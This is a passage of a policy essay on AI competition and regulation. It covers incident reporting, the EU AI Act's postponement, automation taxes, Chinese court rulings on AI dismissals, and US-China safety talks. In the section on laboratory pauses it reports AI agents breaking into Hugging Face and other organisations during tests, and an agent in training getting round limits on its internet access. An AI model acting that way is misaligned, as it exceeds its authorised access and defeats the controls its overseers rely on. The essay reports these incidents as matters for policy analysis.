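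Courts and insurers also need to know what went wrong. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, so airlines can learn from each other's near misses. If only one hospital published its AI's errors, it would look worse than those that kept quiet, which is a good reason to require every hospital to report them. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't cover the hospitals and banks that use those models.

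### Rules and taxes for a whole industry

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling explained that ice hockey players who would have voted for compulsory helmets still played without them because nobody wanted to give opponents even a small advantage. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players, who could then protect themselves without falling behind each other. A rule that every courier must test for a month would work the same way, provided someone enforced it. If hurrying earns a firm 3 and inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 12 to deter hurrying.

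The European Union's AI Act sets common rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and lending. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, describes the change.

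The European Commission had argued that firms couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. This is reasonable, since firms can't follow a common rule until they know what it requires. But the delay penalised companies that had prepared on time, because they had spent money that slower rivals hadn't. If firms expect the next deadline to move too, fewer will prepare for it.

A tax would let firms hurry but charge them for it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas propose a charge on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose as a result. In their seven-firm example, the charge is $30, which would cut the share of tasks each firm automates from 65 per cent to the 35 per cent that all seven would choose together. Even at the wrong rate, the tax could do some good. At $15, firms would automate 50 per cent of their tasks, which halves the excess and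 removes three-quarters of the loss it causes, because that loss grows with the square of the excess.

Other popular proposals don't change the incentive to automate in this model. A firm that pays a fixed share of its profits in tax still earns most by automating the same number of tasks. A universal basic income would make displaced workers less poor, but wouldn't change what a firm gains from automating one more task. Severance pay would reduce that gain and also give displaced workers money to spend. At $20 a task, it would shrink the gap between how much firms automate when they decide separately and how much they would automate if they decided together from 30 percentage points to about 21.

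Voluntary agreements between firms would probably unravel. If four of the seven agreed to hold back, they would stop automating at 50 per cent and each gain about $2.80 per task compared with having no AI, up from $1.60. But the three outsiders would each gain $4.60, and a member that quietly broke the agreement would gain $3.90. The others might not notice, because they can't see how much work a rival has automated.

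A tax authority would have some of the same difficulty, because payroll records don't show when software drafts half of a clerk's letters. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and audits of what firms buy, which a government, unlike a competitor, can demand. A national tax would still miss foreign rivals, and the right rate depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they found better-paid jobs, the right policy under the model would be a subsidy instead.

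South Korea's "robot tax", usually described as the first, reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, so the government did not have to count tasks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Governments that still subsidise automation could copy the policy fairly easily, but it is much milder than the tax in the model.

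### Chinese rulings on dismissals

China has tried to discourage layoffs without discouraging AI. A quality supervisor named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) at a technology company in Hangzhou, where he checked the output of language models until the models took over the work. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou won at arbitration, in a district court and on appeal, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

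Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The appeal court decided that replacing someone with AI was not such a change, and that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. In an earlier Beijing case, an arbitration panel found that a company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive, so it could not pass the risk on to the map data collector it had dismissed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes what is probably the same case, and reports that the worker, who claimed double the statutory severance, also won in court and on appeal.

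Officials want employers to notice these rulings. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the government has publicised three of them and that the Hangzhou ruling has special status as a model for later cases. If courts everywhere follow it, a company that keeps its staff will have less reason to fear that rivals will gain by dismissing theirs.

But the rulings don't stop firms from automating, and the cost of losing a case may be too low to deter them. Zhou's employer had offered him about a year's pay. Even if it had to pay twice that, it would save as much in salary within about two years, not counting the cost of the AI. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that Chinese firms also have strong reasons to cut costs, because the slow economy has squeezed their profits and the Iran war has raised their expenses.

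A Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg, calls individual lawsuits too weak a tool for a shock of this size, since each dismissed worker must go through a slow and uncertain legal process. It also warns that companies may hire fewer people if they can't easily dismiss them. That would hurt young people most, whose unemployment rate in Chinese cities is already above 16 per cent. The rulings are too recent to show whether either effect is large.

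### Testing in stages and keeping skills

A firm can introduce a new tool in stages. A courier with 1,000 vans, for example, could start by putting an AI assistant in 50. Suppose the assistant causes an average of one accident a month for every 100 vans. Starting small would avoid most of the accidents, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the 50 vans would have none in the first month, and the firm might then conclude that the assistant was safe. With 300 vans, the chance of having no accidents falls to 5 per cent, but the firm should expect three. Staged introduction therefore usually catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones.

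Rivals could avoid part of this problem by sharing results. Six firms that each tried the assistant in 50 vans would together learn about as much as one firm that tried it in 300, and none would fall behind the others.

Some professions also practise without their tools. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of autopilots was weakening their skills. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS. A navy has reason to pay for such training because it could lose ships without it. A hospital under pressure to shorten its waiting list has less reason, so requiring all hospitals to provide such training would help.

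Practising without AI can harm patients if the doctor finds fewer growths that way. For scans, hospitals could avoid this by having the doctor record her own answer before she sees the AI's. She would still get practice, and the patient would still benefit from the tool. This takes longer than starting from the AI's answer, so a hospital in a hurry would be tempted to drop it.

### What the laboratories did alone

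Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. A company with such a lead can pause without falling behind. But the change makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is often when race models predict the most danger.

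Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

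In September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A company can evidently hold back alone, at least for a few weeks. But these pauses followed failures of the companies' own models, for which they could expect investigations and lost trust, so the companies were likely to bear an unusually large share of the harm from carrying on. Their rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced its new leading model on 30 September, while OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

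On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

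Letting evaluators in slows a company only a little, and could eventually reassure its rivals that it keeps its promises. Slowing down is a far greater sacrifice, so companies understandably want others to do it too. They may also need a government's help, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force and doesn't provide that help.

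### Whether rules favour the reckless

Anthropic defended its February change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Governments make a similar argument about countries. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

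This is a good argument against rules that bind only one side. If one courier firm has to run trials and the other doesn't, the careful firm ends with 3 and the careless one with 13. At first the total harm falls by half, because only one firm is hurrying. But if customers keep moving to the careless firm until the careful one has no business left, the careless firm may do as much harm as both did before.

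A government can apply the same rule to everyone who sells in its territory, including foreign companies, as the EU does with its AI Act. A hospital or a local courier can't lose much business to a country with looser rules. Such a rule can even help careful firms, because it stops careless ones from taking their customers. It helps them less if it mainly demands paperwork, which takes careful and careless firms equally long and burdens small firms more than large ones.

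Exporters and armies are harder to protect, because their rivals may be outside any one government's reach.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had held the first round by the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

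During that visit the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next meeting would be by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

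Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the planned US-China AI incident channel to cover incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, agree on a threshold for telling the other government, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. In mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

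A channel like this could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it doesn't reduce what rivals gain by rushing. Similar efforts have both succeeded and failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, and the agreement outlasted the Cold War. But in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

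Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a clear change from his position in September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes he gave no details.

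Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

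The broader promise is also vaguer. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target is involved in the decision but has little chance of noticing a mistake. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Inspectors could count missiles under the nuclear treaties, but they can't see from outside whether an officer checked a recommendation before approving it. Armies could keep secure records of each approval, but they would be reluctant to share them with a rival because the records could reveal how they choose targets.

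Sharing methods for testing AI may be easier. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Each has a reason to help the other, because a Chinese warning system that raises fewer false alarms also makes Americans safer. But some test results would reveal weaknesses. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to say less.

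The wider contest has continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect such curbs to test the improvement in relations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in confidence-building talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
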